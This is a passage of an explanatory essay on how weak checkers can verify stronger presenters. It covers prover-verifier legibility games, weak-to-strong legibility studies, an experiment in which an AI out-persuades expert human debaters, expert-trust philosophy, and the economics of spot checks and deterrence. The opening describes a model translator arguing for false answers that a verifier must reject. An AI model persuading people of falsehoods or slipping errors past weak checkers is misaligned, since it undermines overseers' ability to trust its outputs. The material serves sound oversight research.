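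If the solver is wrong 43% of the time and the translator keeps its answers, the translator must often argue for something false. The reward discourages it from making those arguments especially convincing, but the user still relies on the verifier to reject them. Kim and Lee therefore treat correctness and checkability as separate properties.

The checker may also be reading an argument that the solver never used. This matters only to someone who wants more than the answer, such as a developer trying to find out why the solver went wrong. The same is true of the mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument and its Lean version.

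### Questions, and harder problems

In the game that Kirchner and colleagues used, the verifier reads one finished solution and can't ask about it. They expect that several rounds of questions would make training much more efficient, as the theory of interactive proofs suggests. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) gives a general framework for games like this between trained models. In its main example, a weak but trusted model that can't write a program itself questions a stronger model to find out whether the stronger model's program meets its specification. The paper also proposes new forms of the game, including some with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

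Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also tested legibility, on harder problems, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from twelve openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic questions in a law school admissions test. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and recorded whether the weak model could finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer extracts and averaged the results. They did not train the models to be legible.

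The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh for helping weak models. The full results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which says that the highest-performing models rank lowest on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for helpfulness. Across all the models, accuracy and helpfulness had only a weak negative correlation (−0.39), so the legibility tax is not inevitable.

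Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge complete solutions, because helping a model finish a problem is different from helping it spot a mistake. Some of the mistakes were the strong models' own, and the researchers planted others. In mathematics, the models whose reasoning was most helpful also tended to be the easiest to check. The checker's score combines how many mistakes it caught with how many of the mistakes it reported were real. On DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the score was 0.90 for planted mistakes and 0.85 for natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.47. A test that uses only planted mistakes can therefore make a checker look much better than it is.

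These are correlations, so they don't show that training a model to be more helpful would make its mistakes easier to catch. Longer reasoning tended to be more helpful, and controlling for length considerably weakened the link for natural mistakes in mathematics. The study used no human checkers.

In graduate-level science, helpful reasoning did not make mistakes easier to catch once the researchers controlled for length. They think this is because the weak models lacked the necessary facts. A weak checker can redo a step of algebra, but if a solution relies on an unfamiliar chemistry fact, the checker has to look it up or trust whoever supplied it.

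## Judging the source when the argument cannot be judged

A checker who can't verify the facts in an argument may still find it convincing. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how this can go wrong. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. He found the replies to those rebuttals convincing too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

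He stopped believing such arguments after reading other cranks. They all seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. So some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong, and he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If somebody shows him a good argument that they are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

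If false arguments convince Alexander as often as true ones, Bayes' rule implies that being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the belief he started with. He applies this reasoning only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should apply it much more widely, because a clever enough talker could argue them into anything.

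Someone who refuses all arguments can never be corrected. His policy has perfect soundness but no completeness, because it rejects good arguments along with bad ones, and it leaves him with whatever beliefs he was raised with. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He also concedes that people who lack this defence are more likely to become Velikovskians or terrorists, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

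The objection is weaker against a person who ignores his own reaction to an argument but passes the argument on to people who can judge it, because they can still find the error. This only works if such people exist and he can identify them.

### "You haven't engaged with the arguments"

People with unusual beliefs often complain that their critics have not engaged with the arguments, and that those who have engaged mostly agree. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this complaint can be accurate even when the belief is false.

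Suppose the case for a claim comes in five rounds, each round persuades 70% of the people who hear it, and anyone who isn't persuaded leaves. Of 1,000 people, 240 stay to hear the fifth round and 168 of them end up believing the claim. So 70% of those who heard the whole case agree with it. But if all 1,000 had been made to listen to the end, only those 168, or 17%, would have accepted every step.

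The sceptics also look less credible than they are. They give up on the argument at different steps, and most people who heard any given step accepted it. A believer can therefore truthfully say that each sceptic's objection does not persuade most people who know the reply.

Agreement among people who have studied the arguments for a claim is weak evidence when only those who already found the arguments plausible kept studying. This selection doesn't count against the claim either, because it happens with true claims too. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen people to hear the whole case, ideally along with the best case against it.

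### How persuasive a presenter can be

Alexander says he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person and that some experts could do the same to him. AI systems can now out-argue the experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

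The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. Some had placed in the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

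| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

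The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The experiments mostly tested political opinions, which have no agreed right answers, so the results don't show how often the AI could persuade people of something false. People may also have had good reason to change their minds, since more facts make a better case if they are accurate and fairly chosen. But someone in a 14-minute chat can hardly check the facts or how they were chosen, and how convinced they end up depends partly on how fast the other side can type, regardless of who is right.

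### Blind trust and the two experts

If a checker can't rely on his reaction to the argument, he can try to judge the person who makes it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. He still thought people could gain knowledge this way. Levy takes this to mean that those who trust the right experts gain knowledge, but are lucky to have trusted well.

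Goldman agrees that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for a claim, but says the layperson can have other grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, a listener has much more reason to believe it if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than if he turns out to be a nine-year-old.

Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that we may accept what people tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since we can't believe both. He calls the problem of choosing between them the novice/2-expert problem and suggests five kinds of evidence that might settle it: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases,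 and their track records.

### Watching the experts argue

A novice can't judge most of what experts say in a debate. Goldman calls these statements esoteric and the ones a novice can check exoteric. But a novice who can't follow the esoteric statements may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and considers it a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can give without knowing more.

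This sign is easy to fake. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A novice can count the unanswered points but can't tell whether the answers were any good. The problem is worse with a machine like the one in the persuasion experiments, which can write 294 words in an instant and so need never leave a point unanswered.

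### Counting experts

A view isn't always more credible because more experts hold it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, his followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

He makes this precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose that an expert X believes a hypothesis H, and we then learn that a second expert, Y, believes it too. Y's agreement should raise our confidence only if

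P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

So Y must have some tendency to disagree with X when X is wrong. She might have done her own experiment, or looked for holes in X's reasoning and found none. If she is just as likely to agree with X when he is wrong as when he is right, her opinion adds nothing for anyone who already has his, even if she sometimes disagrees with him.

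How much a second opinion adds can vary a lot. Suppose that Beth gets five out of six true-or-false questions right, and that Chad gives the same answer as Beth:

| How Chad reached his answer | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| He copied Beth | 83% |
| He checked Beth's answer, and would have caught half of her mistakes | 91% |
| He worked independently and is as good as Beth | 96% |

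The middle row assumes that Chad never "corrects" a right answer.

Experts can also be dependent without ever having met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one woman, Dawn, uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, each answer is equally likely to be right. Everyone who looks at the strut was bound to give the same answer, so together they count as one opinion. When experts agree, we should ask whether we could have predicted their agreement before hearing what they concluded.

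Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion can add something even when it isn't independent. He gives a qualified defence of counting experts, arguing that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives an example of how a copied opinion might matter. If Chad copies Beth only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic, his agreement shows that someone looked into her reliability and was satisfied.

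Barnett has a good answer to this. If we didn't know how Chad's inquiry would turn out, we couldn't have predicted that he would agree, so his opinion was never completely dependent. If we already knew that he had approved of Beth, his approval counts in her favour, but his copying adds nothing to it. This preserves the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing, but it also means fewer opinions are completely dependent than the guru example suggests. For example, scientists who accept a colleague's result because they know her work is careful are less dependent on her than the guru's followers are on the guru.

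Coady also draws on the economics of information cascades, in which people sensibly follow those who went before them. Suppose people choose in turn between two equally likely answers. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier choices. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should choose it as well, even if his own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. So should everyone after him. A hundred people will then agree, but they will be right only 84% of the time, the same as the first two alone.

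A presenter can fake agreement by recruiting followers, or people who all rely on the same source. He can also attack a genuine consensus by calling it groupthink. Levy says that climate change deniers regularly do this, and that a novice has trouble answering them because scientists do depend on each other. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and members of a laboratory usually can't replicate each other's work. Judging how much of this dependence is healthy takes expertise in the field.

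### Credentials and interests

Credentials are easy to look up. A degree or a professional licence shows that established experts tested someone and were satisfied, but it only helps a novice who has reason to trust those experts. In long-running disputes, Levy says, both sides usually have excellent credentials. Companies that wanted to cast doubt on the science of tobacco and climate change found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Such campaigns have also set up institutions and prizes that look much like genuine ones to an outsider.

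Evidence of bias is often easier to get than evidence of skill. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Either way, we learn little from a favourable conclusion in a company-funded study, because such studies rarely reach unfavourable ones.

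If a novice knows only that one of two experts has a reason to lie and the other doesn't, the novice should trust the second. Presenters know this and hide their interests. The tobacco industry paid for a great deal of legitimate research on rarer causes of lung cancer, which won it friends among scientists and drew attention away from smoking. Experts accused of bias can also easily make the same accusation in return. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, so their opponents can say they are compromised too. Levy doesn't believe the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust will find it hard to work this out.

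Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, for example if everyone in it exaggerates their findings to attract funding. The novice then has no unbiased expert to turn to, and the experts' agreement makes things worse by reassuring him.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some of her past ones, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on the day can look up and see. Likewise, a driver with no idea how to fix his car can tell whether it starts after the repair.

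A few successes may be enough reason to trust an expert who had many ways to be wrong. A doctor who picks a cure from tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to have guessed. Experts who have proved themselves can vouch for others or train them, so a novice needs to check only a few records personally.

A source can fake a good record by hiding its failures. Suppose a swindler emails 6,400 people a prediction about the stock market, telling half that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who got the right prediction, and splits them again. After six weeks, 100 people have seen him get six out of six. They can't tell from their emails that he is no better at predicting the market than anyone else, because they don't know about the other 6,300 people.

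An honest track record can also mislead. Levy points out that you can tell whether the new brake pads from your mechanic work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. You could ask what your friends' mechanics recommend, but your friends may drive differently. On larger questions, even experts may disagree about who was right. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If it remains unclear whether recessions increase deaths overall, a novice can hardly judge which economists and epidemiologists were right about COVID lockdowns.

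Even perfect access to honest records might not be enough. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. Some reason more carefully than others. In one version they rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also move their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records.

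Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate on average. In the early rounds, the scientists with the best records were often just lucky, and their mistakes spread because everyone was listening to them. Listening also made reputation a much poorer guide to who was right. Once the scientists held similar beliefs, their predictions did about equally well, so their records could no longer separate good reasoners from bad ones. (By then, it also mattered less whom an outsider chose.)

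Huang found that accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited fifty rounds before listening to anyone, and only modestly when half of them picked their advisers at random. Both remedies are hard to apply. Waiting is often impractical, since real experiments can be expensive and decisions urgent, and few scientists would volunteer to pick advisers at random, because they could end up taking advice from colleagues with poor records.

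This model is simple and covers a single problem. A similar model by other researchers, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gave much more optimistic results. So the results don't show that track records do more harm than good. The lesson for a novice is to look for long records, preferably ones that experts built up before they began listening to each other.

### Should novices stop trying?

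Levy concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a solution to the novice/2-expert problem. Experts who pass judgement on a field outside their own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing, are unreliable, and a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is in an even worse position. The novice cannot properly use any of Goldman's criteria in a lasting dispute without the expertise he lacks.

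Levy accepts that people use these criteria and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks people use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the people they appoint, and someone who trusts different institutions will just as conscientiously trust the people those institutions appoint. Telling that second person to check credentials won't help because they have already checked them.

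This is convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, but Levy selected the hard cases. He acknowledges that when a track record is easy to read, people use it and the dispute soon ends. The disputes that remain are therefore the ones where the criteria failed, and we can learn little from them about how often the criteria work. A homeowner choosing between two plumbers, for example, doesn't need to settle a long-running dispute among experts.

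Goldman's eclipse example is also hard to fit into Levy's account, because people who see an eclipse begin at the predicted minute have a reason to trust astronomers that doesn't depend on already trusting an institution. Levy could reply that the people who most need help are arguing about things they can't see for themselves. Goldman would largely agree, since he calls the novice's situation "often daunting" and describes his own conclusion as mixed.

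Goldman and Levy differ more over how to help novices. Goldman asks what kind of education would make them better at judging experts, while Levy would rather change the signals they rely on. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and governments found other ways to vouch for goods and credit. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits that this could give someone a lot of power to abuse.

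### Does a good argument make authority irrelevant?

This all assumes that the checker can't judge the argument. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky considers what happens when the checker can. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, we should believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good, full technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's fame should count for very little.

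His explanation is that truth affects expert opinion through the arguments:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, which is evidence that the claim is true. Someone who already knows how good the argument is learns nothing more from the expert:

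P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

Statisticians say that the argument screens off the expert's belief. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. The fact that it is night is some evidence that the pavement is slippery, but it adds nothing once you know whether the sprinkler is on.

He allows several exceptions. An expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Judging a step may also take intuition that comes only with thirty years of experience. So he thinks it legitimate to give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. Even so, he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

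He also requires that the listener understand the argument, since otherwise the technical details are "just impressive noises". This condition matters most for a weak checker, who can usually judge an argument only in part. An example shows how much weight such a checker should give to authority.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones have a good argument. The reader can tell a good argument from a bad one 70% of the time. The expert can do so 95% of the time and believes the claim if she thinks the argument is good. Their mistakes are independent.

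If the claim is true, the reader will like the argument with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it is false, he will like it with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. So if he likes the argument, there is a 66% chance that the claim is true.

He then learns that the expert believes it. The probability that both approve is

- 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.60 if the claim is true
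- 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.08 if it is false

and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08) is 88%. The table also shows what happens if the reader dislikes the argument or the expert rejects it, and compares him with a reader who never misjudges an argument.

| | Expert's view unknown | Expert believes the claim | Expert doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader likes the argument | 66% | 88% | 19% |
| Weak reader dislikes the argument | 34% | 81% | 12% |
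| Perfect reader finds the argument good | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect reader finds the argument bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Yudkowsky is right that the expert's opinion changes nothing for a reader who can judge the argument perfectly. A weak reader knows only how good the argument looks to him, and the expert's belief is a second, more reliable indication of how good it is. If he finds the argument unconvincing but the expert believes the claim, he should still think the claim is probably true.

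Someone who knew only that the expert believed the conclusion would give it a probability of 86%. Reading the argument moves the weak reader only to 88% or 81%, so for him the expert's authority nearly screens off the argument.

These figures assume that the expert is honest and that her mistakes are independent of the reader's. If she would endorse the claim whatever the argument, the reader's confidence should return to 66%. If the presenter can build arguments that look good to both the expert and the reader, their two approvals justify less than 88% confidence.

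The reader also has to know his own accuracy, and 70% may be optimistic against a skilled persuader. If his accuracy falls to 50%, finding the argument convincing leaves the chance that it is right at 50%, as happened to Alexander with Velikovsky. Learning that an honest expert believes the argument would still raise that chance to 86%.

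## When relying on authority saves time and when it invites exploitation

An honest expert's word can be better evidence than a weak reader's own opinion of the argument. But people also cite authorities to stop others from asking questions, which worried the English philosopher John Locke. In 1690 he listed four kinds of argument used to win agreement, or at least to silence opposition. One is to cite somebody whose learning, eminence or power commands respect, so that anyone who disagrees seems immodest or even insolent. Locke called this *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the argument from modesty.

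People can also demand that an opponent accept their proof or produce a better one, or they can use his own principles against him. Locke thought that only the remaining kind of argument, which offers proof or evidence about the matter itself, teaches us anything. Locke pointed out that he might keep quiet out of respect for someone who was wrong.

Locke's point about modesty is sound. A listener would be just as embarrassed to question a false claim as a true one, so we can't tell from his silence whether the claim is true. But if Locke meant that an expert's opinion is never evidence, he went too far, as Goldman's example of the mathematics professor shows.

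### Questions for an expert

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton also saw this danger. As Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, explains, a clever arguer can exploit our deference to experts by making anyone who questions them look presumptuous. But he thinks appeals to experts are often reasonable. If an expert says something within her field, we may tentatively accept it, as long as we are prepared to ask six questions:

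- How credible is she as an expert?
- Is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What did she say that implies the claim?
- Is she personally reliable?
- Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
- Is her assertion based on evidence?

Once somebody asks one of these questions, the appeal to authority no longer supports its conclusion until the presenter answers the question adequately, and each good answer strengthens the appeal.

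A presenter who can't answer may still be right. Walton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red, unless a red lamp is shining on it. But the lamp doesn't show that the object is some other colour. Similarly, if an astronomer says that Pluto is not a planet and we discover that he is untrustworthy, we lose a reason to believe him but gain no reason to think that Pluto is a planet.

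A hostile listener could keep asking questions for ever. Walton's solution is to divide the burden of proof. The presenter must answer some questions as soon as somebody asks them, while others count against the appeal to authority only if the listener brings evidence. This seems fair, because an expert should be able to say what her claim is based on, but somebody who accuses her of dishonesty should have a reason.

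Some writers are much more sceptical about experts. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that an expert's word gives little or no support to a claim, citing studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. David Freedman, in a 2010 book, concluded that about two-thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Walton takes these failures as a reason to question experts instead of simply deciding whether to trust them. But nobody has time to put all six questions to everyone who tells them something.

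### Reasons on request

Suppose Joe, at the bus stop, says interest rates are about to go up. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *Assessing authorities*, a chapter of a critical thinking textbook, point out that we could ask for his credentials or his evidence. They recommend asking for the evidence if we are competent to judge it, though they accept that there often isn't time. If we rely on his credentials, he should be a genuine authority on the subject, other authorities should largely agree with him, and he should be speaking honestly.

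Relying on credentials saves time when the presenter has good reasons and could produce them on request, and when the listener would gain too little from checking them to justify the effort. For example, an engineer might tell a homeowner that she needs a steel beam before she removes a wall, and add that his calculations are in a folder that any other engineer can check. She may sensibly take his advice without ever opening the folder.

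Another engineer with the same qualifications gives the same advice. When she asks to see his calculations, he says he has been doing this for thirty years and asks whether she is calling him a liar. The first engineer let her decide how much to check, but this one is using his authority to refuse her request and try to make that decision for her.

A presenter may refuse to show his reasons because he is busy or because the evidence includes other people's medical records, so a refusal doesn't prove that he is dishonest. But the listener should then judge his claim only by what she knows about his reliability, and shouldn't trust him more because of reasons that nobody has seen. An offer to show the reasons is also easy to make if nobody ever accepts it, so somebody should occasionally accept and check them.

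### What a check is worth

Gibbons and Kingsbury say that most of what we hear doesn't matter very much, and that we should check more carefully when it does. A simple rule makes this more precise. Let q be the probability that a claim is wrong, L the loss from accepting it if it is, d the share of errors that a check would catch, and C the cost of the check. Checking pays if

q × d × L > C

Suppose that a check costs £30 and catches 80% of errors, and that accepting a wrong claim would cost £1,000. If 5% of such claims are wrong, the check prevents an average loss of £40, so it is worth making. If only 2% are wrong, it prevents an average loss of £16, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 3.75%. If Freedman's two-thirds error rate applied to these claims, the check would prevent an average loss of £533.

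The rule also depends on who does the checking. A layperson who catches only one error in five would save £10 at the 5% error rate, so she shouldn't spend £30 on checking. She could sensibly pay somebody more competent up to £40.

These figures assume that the check never rejects a right answer. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, and each of these mistakes costs £500. At the 5% error rate, this adds an average cost of £9.50, which cancels almost all of the check's £10 net gain.

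A check may be worth making for a group even if it isn't worth it for any one member. If ten people each have £1,000 at stake on the same claim, and 2% of such claims are wrong, one check saves the group £160 on average. They could split the £30 cost of the check and pay £3 each. But if each of them assumes somebody else has checked, nobody will.

### When the presenter can respond

Relying on a presenter's past error rate assumes that the rate will stay the same, but the presenter can change it. Suppose a supplier's claims have been wrong only 2% of the time, so the buyer stops checking. If the supplier notices, he can now make false claims without risk. His good record may no longer be a reliable guide, because he built it while the buyer was still checking.

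To deter him, the buyer must check often enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let g be what he gains when a false claim gets through, and F the penalty he pays if the buyer catches him. If she checks a randomly chosen share r of his claims, he earns on average

(1 − rd)g − rdF

from each false claim. This is negative only if

r > g / (d(g + F))

With a gain of £100, a penalty of £900 and a check that catches 80% of false claims, she needs to check just over one claim in eight to deter him. If there is no penalty, the formula gives 125%, so even checking every claim wouldn't deter him, because he loses nothing when she catches him and one false claim in five still gets through. If she checked every claim, any penalty above £25 would deter him.

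A larger penalty allows fewer checks. With a penalty of £12,400, she would need to check only about one claim in a hundred. But many suppliers couldn't pay that much, and a mistaken check could ruin an honest supplier.

If the buyer could commit to checking one claim in eight, it would cost her £3.75 per claim and the supplier would have no reason to cheat. Without that commitment, once he stops cheating, her checks find nothing, and by the earlier cost rule she should stop checking. Then he can start cheating again.

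If neither side can commit, they reach a balance only when he cheats 3.75% of the time and she checks one claim in eight. At that point, neither gains by changing their own rate alone. But her average loss is £37.50 per claim, ten times what the promised checks would have cost. So it can be worth keeping up checks that never seem to find anything.

### What spot checks miss

So far, a check has meant testing a whole claim. Often the checker can test only part of it. Suppose that an argument has 200 steps and she checks 20 of them, chosen at random:

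| Bad steps in the argument | Chance that she checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 89% |

She would need to check 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the bad one if there were only one. If there were five, she would need to check 74 to have the same chance of finding at least one.

Spot checks are good at finding widespread faults but poor at finding isolated ones. They suit an expenses claim, where one false receipt among 200 usually does little harm, but not a mathematical proof, which can fail because of a single step. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem, but most arguments can't be rewritten in that form.

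A presenter can take advantage of this by putting all his dishonesty into one step. A spot check then catches him only 10% of the time. With the same gain of £100 and penalty of £900, he would be no worse off for cheating even if every claim were spot-checked. If he needed five bad steps, spot-checking about a quarter of his claims would be enough to deter him.

### Choosing which fact to check

A checker who decides at random what to check ignores what the presenter says. Economists have studied how she can use his claims to decide, even if she can't punish him for lying.

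In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), a worker tells an employer how well he did in two previous jobs, but the employer has time to interview only one of the worker's former bosses. In a simple version, his performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1, while the worker wants the job whatever the numbers are.

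If the employer ignores what the worker says, her best rule is to check his number for one job and hire him if it is at least a half. She will be wrong 25% of the time. She could instead ask him for both numbers, check one at random, and hire him if it is true and the claimed total is high enough. This does no better, because an unsuitable worker can tell the truth about one job and exaggerate the other, and he will get away with it half the time.

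She does better by asking him to name a job in which he scored at least two-thirds, and hiring him only if she confirms that score. This rule still wrongly rejects a worker who scored 0.6 in both jobs and wrongly accepts one who scored 0.7 and 0.1. But it is wrong only one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule can do better in this case.

She can't avoid mistakes altogether. Suppose each job went either well or badly, and she wants only workers who did well in both. A worker says he did. If she accepts him after checking the first job, she would also accept someone who did well only in that job and told the same story. If she checks the second job instead, she has the same problem with someone who did well only in the second. If she rejects him to avoid this, she may reject a good worker. Glazer and Rubinstein show that her chances of a mistake with these three kinds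 of worker must add up to at least 100%.

They also show that whenever two facts matter and the listener can check one, her best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let s be the probability that the speaker's request is justified. If she rejects every request, she is wrong with probability s. If she hears his claims and checks one at random, she accepts every justified request and at most half of the unjustified ones, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − s)/2. The smaller of s and (1 − s)/2 is at most a third.

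Sometimes a random check is the best a judge can do. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. If each witness could have given any of ten equally likely accounts, learning one account gives the judge no information about whether the other matches it. If she asks the lawyer what both witnesses said and then checks one at random, she is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

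None of these rules stops people from lying. A listener who can't penalize lying should expect people to support unjustified requests with false claims, but she can still make fewer mistakes by choosing carefully what to check and what result to require.

### What people do when they can check one card

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this kind of game on 192 people at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards, each worth between 1 and 9, and told a receiver what they were, but he could lie. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. She earned a point for accepting a hand worth at least 11 or rejecting one worth less. The sender earned a point whenever she accepted. The players changed partners at random over 30 rounds.

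In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender chose which card to show her.

| | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Bad hands reported truthfully | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| Good hands reported truthfully | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Receiver's decisions that were right | 76.7% | 78.2% |

Most senders with bad hands lied, as the theory would suggest. Letting senders choose the evidence made no significant difference to the receivers' accuracy. Senders who claimed to have a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time. A receiver who realises this can treat the card shown as the sender's best, and believe the claim only if that card is high enough.

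Receivers who chose which card to check picked the one with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. They would have done better to check it every time. Against the lies that senders actually told, a receiver would have been right 84.8% of the time by always checking that card and accepting only if the sender claimed a good hand and the card was as stated and worth at least 7. A receiver who checked a card at random and accepted any claimed good hand when that card matched the claim would have been right 79.2% of the time.

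The strong claim was worth checking, even though it may seem more natural to test the weaker one. Of the bad hands, 73% had no card worth 7 or more, so checking the strong claim would have exposed any sender who claimed such a card with one of those hands.

The receivers did worse than they could have, partly because they accepted too readily. When senders chose the card, claimed a good hand and truthfully reported a 6, receivers who saw the 6 accepted more than 40% of the time, though they would have done better to reject. According to Burdea, Montero and Sefton's 2018 version of the paper, receivers using the best theoretical rule would have been right 81.3% of the time on the same cards, even if every sender had lied as effectively as possible.

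These were games between strangers with small sums at stake. People may lie less to somebody they will meet again, or more if they have more to gain. The experiment does show that a simple rule can beat people's judgement about which claim to check.

### Accepting unless somebody objects

A checker with no time to check a claim can accept it provisionally and let others object. *Naysayer proofs*, by Seres, Glaeser and Bonneau, proposes this for networks such as Ethereum. One service on Ethereum has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars having the network check its proofs, but the researchers know of no major service of this kind that has posted an incorrect proof in actual use.

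In their scheme, the presenter posts a claim with a proof, and the network provisionally accepts it without checking. Until a deadline, anyone can check the proof on their own computer and, if they find a flaw, post a "naysayer proof" that shows where it is. The network checks only the alleged flaw and rejects the original proof if the flaw is real. If nobody succeeds before the deadline, the network accepts the claim for good.

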